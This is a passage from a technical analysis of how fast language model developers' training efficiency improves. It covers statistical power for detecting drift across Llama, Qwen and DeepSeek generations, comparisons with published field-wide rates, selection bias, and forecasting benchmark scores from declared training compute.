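Four generations released at equal intervals over two years arrive at 0, 8, 16 and 24 months. Their distances from the average date are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 years, and the squares of these distances add up to 2.22. The standard error of d is therefore 0.63/√2.22, or 0.42 factors of ten a year.

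A true drift of 3x a year is only 1.1 of these standard errors from zero. An estimate of exactly 3x would have a 95% interval from 0.45x to 20x a year, so it couldn't rule out no improvement or a decline. This interval assumes that the size of the scatter is known in advance. If it has to be estimated from the same four models, only two degrees of freedom remain, and the interval widens to between 0.05x and about 200x a year.

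Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. The power to detect a drift of 3x a year is 20% if the scatter is known and 11% if it must also be estimated from the four models. Random guessing would "detect" drift 5% of the time.

Less scatter would make drift easier to detect, and 0.63 may be too high for flagships. Epoch AI has estimated training compute from benchmark scores and checked the method on models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If those errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is a factor of about 2.7, which includes differences between developers. But Epoch AI combined several benchmarks, used only models at least as efficient as Llama 3, and had few models to check. The next table shows the effect of different amounts of scatter, assuming four generations over two years and a true drift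 of 3x a year.

| Source of the scatter | Standard deviation | 95% interval around 3x a year | Power, scatter known | Power, scatter estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, hardest MATH problems | 7.7x | 0.2x to 44x | 13% | 8% |
| Mertens and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 4.3x | 0.45x to 20x | 20% | 11% |
| Epoch AI, several benchmarks | 2.7x | 0.8x to 11x | 38% | 17% |
| Hypothetical | 1.5x | 1.8x to 5x | 98% | 57% |

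An 80% chance of detecting the drift would require scatter of no more than about 1.8x if the scatter were known beforehand, and 1.3x if it weren't. A careful comparison of similar base models on the same tests might reduce the scatter to 1.8x, but the differences between benchmarks for Llama and Qwen suggest that it can't be reduced to 1.3x.

Waiting for more generations is the surest way to gain statistical power, but it is slow. With the MMLU-Pro scatter and one generation every eight months, reaching 78% power takes eight generations, or almost five years. Few developers have kept a model family going that long without changing what kind of model it is. Faster releases help less than a longer record. Releasing eight generations within the same two years only lowers the standard error from 0.42 to 0.34.

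The middle two generations add little precision: the first and last alone give a standard error of 0.44, against 0.42 for all four. Someone with limited time for testing would therefore do better to test mainly the first and last, and use the middle two mostly to see whether efficiency rose steadily or in one jump.

Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, uses the example of California's sea otters, where a single aerial count typically varied by 13%. One flight a year for five years would have a 72% chance of detecting growth of 10% a year. Developers' efficiency grows far faster than the otter population, but its trend is harder to detect because the measurements vary by a factor of 3 or 4.

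### Why more model sizes help less than they seem to

Using every size in each generation would give 16 models, four from each of four generations. If their scatter were independent, the standard error would halve to 0.21, and the power to detect a drift of 3x a year would rise from 20% to 62%.

But models in one generation share their training data, architecture and much of their preparation for tests, so if one does better than expected, the others probably do too. Gerrodette gives a similar warning about repeated counts taken close together, which may not be independent and then improve precision less than their number suggests. If ρ is the share of the variance that all sizes of a generation have in common, and m is the number of sizes, then

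variance of a generation's average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

If the model sizes in a generation share half their variance, testing four sizes per generation gives a standard error of 0.33 for the drift and a power of 30%. If they share 80%, the power is 23%, hardly better than with one model per generation. Even with an unlimited number of sizes, the power would be only 36% when half the variance is shared.

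Ignoring the shared part wastes effort and also produces false trends. Treating the 16 models as independent gives a standard error of 0.21, when the true one is 0.33. A developer with no drift will then appear to have a significant trend about 21% of the time, instead of the test's nominal 5%.

Models of different sizes in the same generation probably have a lot in common, though exactly how much is uncertain. Cai and colleagues tested their framework by using a generation's smaller models to predict the scores of held-out larger ones. Nearly all the scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals, which were tight for most benchmarks but not for GPQA and MuSR. Models that predict one another this well carry much of the same information. Their statistical theory also has precision improving with the number of families, while the number of models in each stays fixed. Their data has 285 models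 but only 170 families, with base and fine-tuned versions counted separately.

Llama 4 is a counterexample, since Scout's multipliers were 2 to 18 times lower than Maverick's. A second size is informative in this case because Meta built the two models so differently. The choice of flagship could therefore have created or hidden a large apparent drift.

Testing extra model sizes still helps establish the slope and shows whether one generation as a whole was more efficient than the last. But a real gain shared by all sizes may not be part of a trend, since the developer may have found one good idea that it can't repeat. Only results from further generations can show whether the gains continue.

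Combining developers is more promising than combining sizes. If their scatter is independent, ten developers with four generations each would give a standard error of about 0.13 for their average drift. An average drift of 3x a year would then be more than three standard errors from zero. But anything that raises every developer's scores at once, such as more developers practicing for the same benchmark, would not average out.

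## Comparing a developer's drift with progress across the field

DeepSeek's gain of 2x to 3x a year on knowledge tests would put it ahead of the field if other developers were improving by 1.5x a year, and far behind if they were improving by 10x. Researchers have published both rates for the whole field, and others as high as 60x. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured. A family's multiplier is therefore comparable only with a field-wide estimate that counts compute, data and capability in the same way.

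### An average over eleven years

The figure people usually quote, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they could find the size, the amount of training data and a score for predicting standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change, which lets parameters and tokens become more productive every year:

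effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective tokens = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are fitted growth rates. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at g_N + g_D even if developers never build a larger model. In the preferred version, it doubles every 8.4 months, which is growth of 2.7x a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.4x a year. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the yearly range to between 1.5x and 64x.

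This is an average for pretraining only, over a long period that includes the arrival of the transformer. It also averages over developers, because the formula gives all models released on the same date the same efficiency. Parameters and tokens enter the formula separately, so it doesn't count over-training as a loss of efficiency. The closest comparison is therefore a family multiplier corrected for over-training.

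### The cheapest model to reach a level

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much higher rate. Scher chose a series of capability levels on an index of benchmark scores. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. His data covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training on scores.

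The median of the lines falls 16x a year, and an average weighted by how reliable Scher judged each line to be falls about 60x a year. The lines vary enormously, and one falls 30,000x a year. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

Records like these fall faster than averages, and they can fall without any progress. In the MMLU-Pro data that Mertens and colleagues collected, models' efficiency varies by a typical factor of 4.3. With that much variation and no improvement in any developer's recipe, the best of 10 models would need about 9 times less compute than a typical one, and the best of 100 about 38 times less. The record would therefore fall about fourfold by chance alone if the number of models that reach a level grew from 10 to 100.

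In the same dataset, the record improved much faster than the average. When small developers are included, the compute of the smallest model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 8,000-fold. A model had already reached that score in January 2023 and the data ends in March 2025, so the record fell at least 54-fold a year, while average progress was about 3.5-fold a year. Some of the fall is probably due to compute that wasn't counted, as with Nvidia's Minitron.

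Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is the right quantity for estimating how soon a small group could train a model as good as today's best. It is a poor measure of a single developer's progress, because a different developer can set each record and none of them has to improve at the rate of the trend across records.

### Adding post-training

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho judged this from the published estimates, whose error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year, and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

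One case he cites supports a lower figure. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, although the two models used about the same training compute. Converting the difference in scores into compute, using the scores of OpenAI's other GPT models, gives an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

Post-training is the weakest part of any such total because developers publish so little about how much compute it takes. The main estimate of a yearly rate is Anthropic's 3x, which the company calls informal and doesn't explain. Multiplying that by 3x for pretraining gives 9x, close to Ho's guess, but Ho doubts that anyone should take Anthropic's number seriously.

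Ho also points out that 10x a year looks strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer recipe would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the measured progress, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

The 10x yearly improvement across the field is for finished models, so it is too high a standard for base models. A developer whose base models improve by 3x a year may be keeping up with the field.

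### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the field's progress through experiments. They trained small models with and without individual innovations, such as newer activation functions and optimisers, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than 2x. Together, the changes they tested made a small transformer 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Improvements can overlap, so multiplying a developer's announced gains may overstate its total gain.

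Those savings came nowhere near the 22,000x that the researchers attribute to the 2024 study. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew as they trained larger models. They extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, and got this breakdown:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x |
| Better balance of parameters and tokens (Chinchilla) | 3.7x |
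| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

From 2012 to 2023, the total gain averages 2.1x a year. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, or 2.23x a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations produce a gain of only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. Developers with large training runs have therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than developers with small ones.

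In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how this inflates measured progress. Suppose developers switch to the transformer in 2018, then change nothing until 2025 except the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, a study of the 2012 to 2025 trend will find an extra tenfold gain from algorithmic progress after 2018, or about 1.4x a year, even though the algorithms did not change.

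Gundlach and colleagues describe the same problem as a choice of reference. They estimate that a mixture-of-experts transformer's efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because compute keeps growing. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

Llama and Qwen generations are all transformers, so a multiplier between two of them includes none of the LSTM's growing disadvantage. Much of a field-wide rate that starts in 2012 comes from that disadvantage, which makes the rate too high a standard for a developer today. The 2.6x gain from everything else works out to only 1.09x a year, which is too low a standard because it leaves out better data and everything invented since 2023.

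The experiments are also a fragile basis for the larger totals. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers at least four powers of ten in compute. A small error in estimating how fast the LSTM falls behind would greatly change the 352x figure.

### How much of the progress is data

Field-wide algorithmic progress normally includes gains from better data, as does a family's multiplier. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the field's progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered and often synthetic text, much of it similar to the tasks they want models to do. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, including DeepSeek's compressed attention and the Muon optimiser.

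For *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han chose a representative public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was worth a 12x increase in compute (1.51x a year), and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth 3.7x (1.24x a year).

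The two gains overlap, so together they yield less than their product. Patel and Han measured the joint improvement at 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x gives about 44x. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between model changes.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model about the size of GPT-2 Small to a set loss as fast as possible, holds the data fixed. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the competition's records that training became about 30 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6x a year. Including a roughly tenfold gain from better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2x a year.

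The speedrun's 1.6x from algorithms alone is well above Patel and Han's 1.24x. Speedrun contributors optimise for one target at one model size, and some of their tricks probably don't work on larger models. Patel and Han used published recipes with limited tuning, and their benchmarks are noisy.

Gundlach doubts that better text explains most of the data gain. OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, while people who reproduce it now use each text once and choose an amount of data better suited to the model's size. He estimates that, with the amount of data held fixed, data quality contributed a gain of only about 2x to 4x over the period. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised benchmarks, where developers can collect text that resembles the test. Qwen's gains fit that view, since they were largest in mathematics while Alibaba was adding mathematical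 data.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection. But some model improvements, such as changes that keep training stable, matter only in large runs. Their estimate of 1.57x a year is therefore reasonable for small training runs and may be too low for flagship models.

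Training costs offer a rough check on the experimental results. Byrnes notes that nanochat, a small model trained seven years after GPT-2, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost about 600 times less to train. He guesses that 6x of this came from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from software that uses the hardware better, 5x from learning algorithms and 8x from data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed. Together they make 40x, or 1.7x a year, which is close to the experimental results. Because the other two also lower costs, a claim about cost, such as Amodei's 4x a year, isn't directly comparable with a rate measured in FLOP.

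### Selection bias

Most of the higher rates come from observing finished models, a method that can mislead even when the data is accurate. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A statistical fit without data on algorithm quality will then attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute, or some of compute's effect to the algorithms.

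Whitfill works this out for training data, and the same algebra holds for compute:

measured growth = (g − s × c) / (1 + s)

Here g is the true growth rate of efficiency and c is the growth rate of compute, both as natural logarithms, while s describes how algorithmic efficiency varies with compute among developers at the same date. If a developer has ten times its rivals' compute, its algorithms are 1.6 (10^0.2) times as efficient as theirs when s is 0.2, and 1/1.6 times as efficient when s is −0.2.

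If efficiency really grows 3x a year and compute grows 4.1x, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the study will report efficiency growth of 2.0x a year when s is 0.2 and 5.6x when s is −0.2. A fairly weak relation between compute and algorithm quality is enough to produce much of the disagreement between published rates.

s could be positive or negative. A company with the money for large training runs can also hire good researchers, which makes s positive. But a company with better algorithms may be able to lead with a modest training run, while a rival uses more compute to make up for worse algorithms. Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, would be an example of negative s if its training runs are also smaller.

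Whitfill simulated the problem with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When the true growth rate was 45% a year, the measured rate was 16.5% if data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. At the extremes, the error reached about 4x. The exact figures depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

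Whitfill also suggests, more speculatively, that the 2024 study overstates the exponential growth rate of progress about ninefold, so 3x a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x. In controlled experiments, loss falls with more data at an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the study's fit. Dividing by an exponent that is too small makes progress look too fast. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data.

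The experiments make such a large correction hard to believe. Researchers set the compute in these experiments, so developers' choices of compute can't bias the results, and they still find progress of about 1.6x a year at small scale. Some upward bias in the 3x figure is quite possible, but 1.13x looks too low.

A family's multiplier avoids most of this problem if its slope is estimated from several model sizes within one generation, because gains from better algorithms then can't be mistaken for gains from more compute. The problem returns if the slope comes from a regression on many developers' models.

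### A yearly rate from the period effects

For the families, the closest match is the regression by Mertens and colleagues, because it uses MMLU-Pro scores and compute calculated as 6ND. Its shared gain of 7.5x runs from the first period to the last. The midpoint of the first period is about 1 April 2023 and that of the last is mid-November 2024, which is 19.5 months later:

7.5^(12/19.5) = 3.5x a year

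The 95% interval is 2.2x to 5.4x if we treat the slope as exact. The midpoints are an approximation. If most of the first period's models came out late in the period, the true gap would be shorter. A gap of 16.5 months, for example, would give 4.3x a year. For the hardest MATH problems, the shared gain of 11x comes to 4.4x a year.

The estimated gain behind this average is spread unevenly. Nearly all of it falls in the 10.5 months between the midpoints of the first two periods, so the estimated rate is about 10x a year at first and slightly below 1x a year afterwards. The rate for any single year is therefore not very reliable.

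Restricting the data to the 122 models from main developers changes the estimate more. The period effect falls to 0.307 and the slope rises to 0.885, so the shared gain over the whole period is 10^(0.307/0.885), or about 2.2x. That is 1.6x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8x to 3.4x, so the estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress.

The estimates differ even more when those 122 models are split by compute. The smaller half shows a total gain of 1.7x, and the larger half shows 51x, or about 11x a year. The larger half would show a bigger gain if gains grew with scale. But its low slope of 0.467 also inflates its result, and each half has just 61 models.

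| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Average efficiency at predicting text | 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach a level | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | All training, including post-training | recent years | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, at the largest scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
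| Gundlach | Algorithms only, at fixed data and size | 2019–2026 | 1.6x |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes, in small runs | 2019–2025 | 1.57x |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | Average efficiency on MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | 3.5x |
| Mertens and colleagues, main developers | Average efficiency on MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | 1.6x |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages four such estimates and arrives at about 2.5x a year. Half the weight goes to a fall of 3.22x a year in the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That suits Tadepalli's purpose of estimating how much research a fixed stock of chips could do, but not a comparison of training efficiency, since a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

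### The families beside the field

The families can be compared like for like with the MMLU-Pro rates only if both use the same slope and the same way of counting compute. The next table applies these to each family's published scores. It counts only the final training run, as Mertens and colleagues generally do, and makes no correction for over-training. For Llama 2 70B, it uses the score in their data, which is 30.2% after correcting for guessing. DeepSeek's interval starts with V3 because the V3.2 base model is essentially the same model.

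| Models | Months | Yearly rate at a slope of 0.789 | Yearly rate at a slope of 0.885 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, all models | 19.5 | 3.5x | – |
| Field, main developers | 19.5 | – | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 4.2x | 3.4x |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 4 Scout | 21 | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| Qwen1.5-72B to Qwen3-32B | 14 | 2.2x | 1.7x |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4.1-Flash | 21 | 1.8x | 1.6x |

Only Maverick kept up with the rate of progress for all models, but every family matched or exceeded the rate for main developers. The second comparison is fairer for companies of this size, although it partly compares Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek with themselves because they are among the main developers.

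None of the differences is large enough to show that a developer improved faster or slower than the field. Even with the smaller estimate of model scatter, a factor of 2.7, a yearly rate from two models 21 months apart is uncertain by a factor of about 5 in either direction. The DeepSeek comparison also assumes that the field has kept the same pace since March 2025, when the data ends. The field's rate includes finished models, whose post-training may have improved over time, while most of the family scores are for base models.

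The estimated rate also depends on which slope is used. DeepSeek's rate on MMLU-Pro is 3.1x a year with the slope from its own V4 models and 1.8x with the field's slope. DeepSeek's own slope is better for forecasting its next model, but a comparison with the field should use the same slope for both. Adding the hypothetical compute for Behemoth's outputs would lower Maverick's rate from 4.2x to 1.4x a year, but adjusting only Meta's rate would be unfair because the field's models also have teacher models whose compute isn't counted.

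The other comparisons give mixed results. The 2024 study's 3x a year is best compared with Qwen's multipliers corrected for over-training, which are higher on MMLU-Pro (3.2x to 6.3x a year) but lower on MMLU (1.0x to 1.9x). In mathematics, Qwen's raw multiplier of 5.8x a year is above the field's 4.4x and DeepSeek's 0.9x is far below it, though the field's figure covers only the hardest problems.

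### Why one developer moves faster or slower

A developer that starts behind can improve faster than the field by catching up. Suppose the field improves by 3x a year and a hypothetical developer, Alder, starts out a quarter as efficient as its rivals. If Alder catches up in two years, its drift over that period is 3 × √4, or 6x a year. Once it has caught up, its drift falls back to 3x a year, even if its researchers are as good as before. The gain of more than 10x that Meta reported with Muse Spark may partly reflect catching up, since Meta's raw efficiency on MMLU had not risen before Llama 4.

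Copying narrows the gaps between developers. When DeepSeek publishes a method and others adopt it, DeepSeek's own drift stays the same but its advantage shrinks. Distillation, another form of copying, can also let a follower improve quickly. It is uncertain how quickly ideas spread, but Mertens and colleagues take the large differences between developers as a sign that important techniques stay private, so the spread may be slower than people often assume.

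New entrants can change the field's average without any developer improving. If half of this year's models come from existing developers and half from new ones that are four times as efficient, the typical (geometric mean) efficiency doubles. Mertens and colleagues allow for this among the ten main developers by giving each its own constant, but they group the others only into three broad size categories. Many of the smaller developers also fine-tune base models that larger companies release, so a better Llama or Qwen can make hundreds of their models more efficient at once. This may partly explain why the gain is 7.5x across all models and only 2.2x among the main developers.

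If a training recipe works better at higher compute, a developer that scales up its runs faster than its rivals will appear to improve faster, even if they all use the same ideas.

Finally, a developer may be aiming at something the yardstick doesn't measure, as Alibaba did when it trained small Qwen models for longer and DeepSeek did in its work on long texts. The comparison still works if all developers over-train more at the same time, because the field's raw rate falls along with each developer's, but a developer that does so alone will look slow even when its research is keeping up.

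## Forecasting the next generation from its compute

To forecast a developer's next model, start from the line that fits its last generation, move along it to the compute the developer declares for the new model, then move up by the expected drift. With scores in log-odds, this is

forecast = S_last + b × log₁₀(C_next / C_last) + b × log₁₀(M)

S_last is the last generation's score at compute C_last, b is the scaling slope, and M is the drift expected between the two releases. A yearly rate of R gives M = R^(months/12), so 3x a year is 1.7x over six months and 5.2x over eighteen.

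The range around the forecast has to allow for luck in both models. The last one may have scored higher or lower than its recipe normally would, and so may the next. If σ is the model scatter and σ_M is the uncertainty about drift, both in factors of ten, the 80% range is

forecast ± 1.28 × b × √(2σ² + σ_M²)

The two models should be of the same kind, such as two base models. If the developer changes the ratio of training tokens to parameters, the compute figures need the over-training correction first. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies it to several model families and fits them with one shared slope, measuring capability by the length of task a model can complete. The straight line is reasonably accurate over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, so a roughly threefold increase is a modest step if the recipe stays the same.

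### A model that scored 60%

Suppose a developer's last model took 10^24.5 FLOP to train and scored 60% after correcting for guessing, and the developer declares 10^25 FLOP for the next one. Suppose also that the slope is 0.79, the value Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro.

A score of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds. The extra compute is half a power of ten, which adds 0.5 × 0.79, or 0.40. The total is 0.80, so the forecast without drift is 69%. A drift of 3x adds 0.477 × 0.79, or 0.38, which raises the total to 1.18 and the forecast to 76%. On a ten-choice test like MMLU-Pro, 76% after correcting for guessing is a raw score of 79%.

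The scatter estimated earlier is a factor of 4.3, or 0.63 orders of magnitude. With this scatter in both models, the 80% range is 1.18 ± 0.90 in log-odds, or 57% to 89%. The next table shows how the range changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Central forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| No drift, scatter of 4.3x | 69% | 47% to 85% |
| Drift of 3x, scatter of 4.3x | 76% | 57% to 89% |
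| The same, with drift uncertain by a factor of 2 | 76% | 56% to 89% |
| Drift of 3x, scatter of 2.7x | 76% | 64% to 86% |
| Drift of 3x, scatter of 1.8x | 76% | 69% to 82% |
| Drift of 3x estimated from the last four generations, scatter of 4.3x | 76% | 54% to 90% |
| Drift of 3x estimated from the last two generations, scatter of 4.3x | 76% | 41% to 94% |

When the drift estimate comes from outside the developer's own record, its uncertainty adds little to the forecast range because the scatter is much larger, but estimating drift from only the developer's last two generations widens the range a great deal. If the last model was twice as efficient as its recipe would normally make it, both the starting score and the estimated drift are too high, so the forecast overstates the next model's effective compute fourfold.

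A sensible compromise is to start from the field's rate and move part of the way towards the developer's own. The weight on the developer's record should be

weight = v / (v + e²)

where v is the variance of true yearly drift between developers and e is the standard error of this developer's estimate. Suppose developers' true rates typically differ by a factor of 2, which makes v about 0.09. Four generations over two years give a standard error of about 0.42, so the weight is about one-third. If the field improves by 3x a year and the developer seems to have improved by 6x, the forecast should use 3.8x.

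The forecast also depends on the slope. With a drift of 3x, the central forecast is 73% if the slope is one standard error lower and 80% if it is one standard error higher. With the slope of 0.467 that Mertens and colleagues found for the main developers' larger models, it is 70%. Part of the error from a wrong slope cancels if the forecaster measured the drift with the same slope. A slope that is too low attributes too little of the improvement to compute and too much to drift, and these two errors cancel exactly if compute grows by the same factor as last time.

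The 57% to 89% range implies a 14% chance that the new model will score below the old one's 60%, despite having three times the compute and a recipe three times as efficient. That seems too high for a flagship, because a company would probably fix such a model or not release it, whereas the scatter estimate includes many specialised and fine-tuned models. The lower end of the range is therefore probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

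### Trying the procedure on past releases

The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek figures allow a rough check. The table below gives forecasts of each newer model's ordinary MMLU-Pro score based on the older model's score, using a slope of 0.79, a drift of 3x a year and a scatter of 4.3x. DeepSeek's time interval again starts at V3's release.

| Step | Change in compute | Forecast without drift | Forecast with drift | 80% range with drift | Actual score |
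|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B to Qwen2-72B | 2.3x | 52% | 55% | 36% to 74% | 56% |
| Qwen2-72B to Qwen2.5-72B | 2.6x | 63% | 65% | 45% to 81% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-32B | 0.9x | 57% | 62% | 42% to 79% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06x | 40% | 46% | 29% to 66% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | 3.0x | 73% | 81% | 65% to 91% | 74% |

All five scores fall within the 80% range. A correctly sized range would contain all five about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the range is too wide. The test also isn't independent, because the slope and scatter come from data that probably includes some of these models.

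Adding drift hardly improves the central forecasts. The average error is 7 points with drift and 8 without, and if we leave out Maverick, the forecasts without drift are slightly better. The largest error by far is for Maverick. Its developer distilled it from a much larger model whose compute the forecast doesn't count, so the error may come from the compute figure as much as from the assumed drift.

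### Forecasts within a recipe and across generations

Forecasts are much more accurate when the recipe stays the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a curve to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out those that scored less than 5 points above chance. It predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 points. Most of the uncertainty in the 57% to 89% range therefore comes from changes in the recipe, not from the curve.

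A forecast is more convincing if the forecaster records it before the result is known. *Meta Models* (2026) did this for a large training run by Marin, an open AI research project. The forecast used four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large one. The next 14 measurements of loss all fell within the forecast's 90% range. Its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law.

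Fourteen measurements from one training run are much weaker evidence than results from 14 separate runs, because neighbouring points on a loss curve tend to be off in the same direction. The run also crashed at about 15% of its planned length, so the forecast for the finished model remains untested. That forecast would have been easy to satisfy, because its range of 1.85 to 2.46 included losses worse than the 2.25 the run had already reached.

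Forecasting across generations is harder. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the slope of performance against compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, and used it to predict GPT-4.5's performance from GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it performed as well as predicted or somewhat better.

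This result supports the use of a borrowed slope, but it is hard to reconcile with steady drift. The two GPT models came out almost two years apart, so at 3x a year, better recipes should have added about another ninefold gain in effective compute and put GPT-4.5 well above a trend based on compute alone. Either OpenAI's pretraining efficiency rose by less than that, or GPT-4.5 turned out worse than expected by chance, or the Llama slope was too steep for GPT models.

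### The tests in Prescriptive Scaling

The largest chronological test is the one by Zhang and colleagues. They used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test scores for open-weight models, and divided them into four periods. The first ends in June 2024, and the other three are the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to one period's scores against the logarithm of pretraining compute:

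score = y₀ + L × sigmoid(a + β × log₁₀(C))

They placed the curve so that about 98% of models scored below it, then checked how many of the next period's models also scored below it. They used the 98th percentile rather than the best score because the best score depends on how many models people trained, and because a few scores look suspicious. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best scored 36%.

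As noted in the comparison with Qwen, the curves held to within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. They did not on the hardest MATH problems, where too many newer models scored above the curve, especially in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which measures how well models follow instructions.

Those results are encouraging, but a curve can have an error of only 2 points and still forecast poorly. If 96% of models fall below the curve instead of 98%, twice as many as expected have beaten it. A curve that was much too high would also pass this test, because even if every model fell below it, the error would be only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises such a curve. On that measure, averaged over all six benchmarks, their curve's error on newer models was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

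Three months is also a short time for efficiency to change. At 3x a year, it rises 1.3x in a quarter, which would increase a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro by only about 2 points. Many of the newer models were fine-tuned from the same base models as the older ones, so they don't test whether a new pretraining recipe is more efficient. Llama 3 8B, for example, was the starting point for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last.

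To test the leaderboard curves over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 other open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3. The curves still lay above the best results on most benchmarks, again with exceptions on MATH, where the gains came mainly from models with more compute. This is better evidence of stability than the quarterly tests, although the typical model can improve without any new score rising above the curve.

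The curve describes the best post-trained models from all developers, which is its main limitation for forecasting one developer's next model. A developer could become much more efficient without reaching the curve. The quarterly tests also covered only levels of compute found in both periods, while a forecaster often needs to go beyond the last generation's largest model. Base models were also less predictable than the best post-trained ones, and those with more compute sometimes scored lower.

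The curve works better as a check on a forecast than as the forecast itself. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 56% on MMLU-Pro, so a forecast of 75% for an open-weight model trained with that much compute would need a good explanation. But the curve isn't a hard limit. Alibaba reports 61.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took less compute, although the company may have run the test differently from the leaderboard.

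### A better recipe or undeclared compute

Suppose the new model in the worked example scores 76%, exactly as the forecast with drift predicted. The developer may have tripled its efficiency and used the 10²⁵ FLOP it declared. Or its recipe may be no better than before, and it may have used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both explanations give the same score, because the forecast depends only on the product of the multiplier and the compute:

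S = a + b × log₁₀(M × C)

A 1.7x gain in efficiency combined with a 1.7x under-declaration would also give 76%. Even a very precise benchmark score cannot distinguish between these cases. The difference matters because laws set thresholds in FLOP. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP should face the EU's extra obligations, but it would avoid them by declaring 10²⁵, which is just within the limit.

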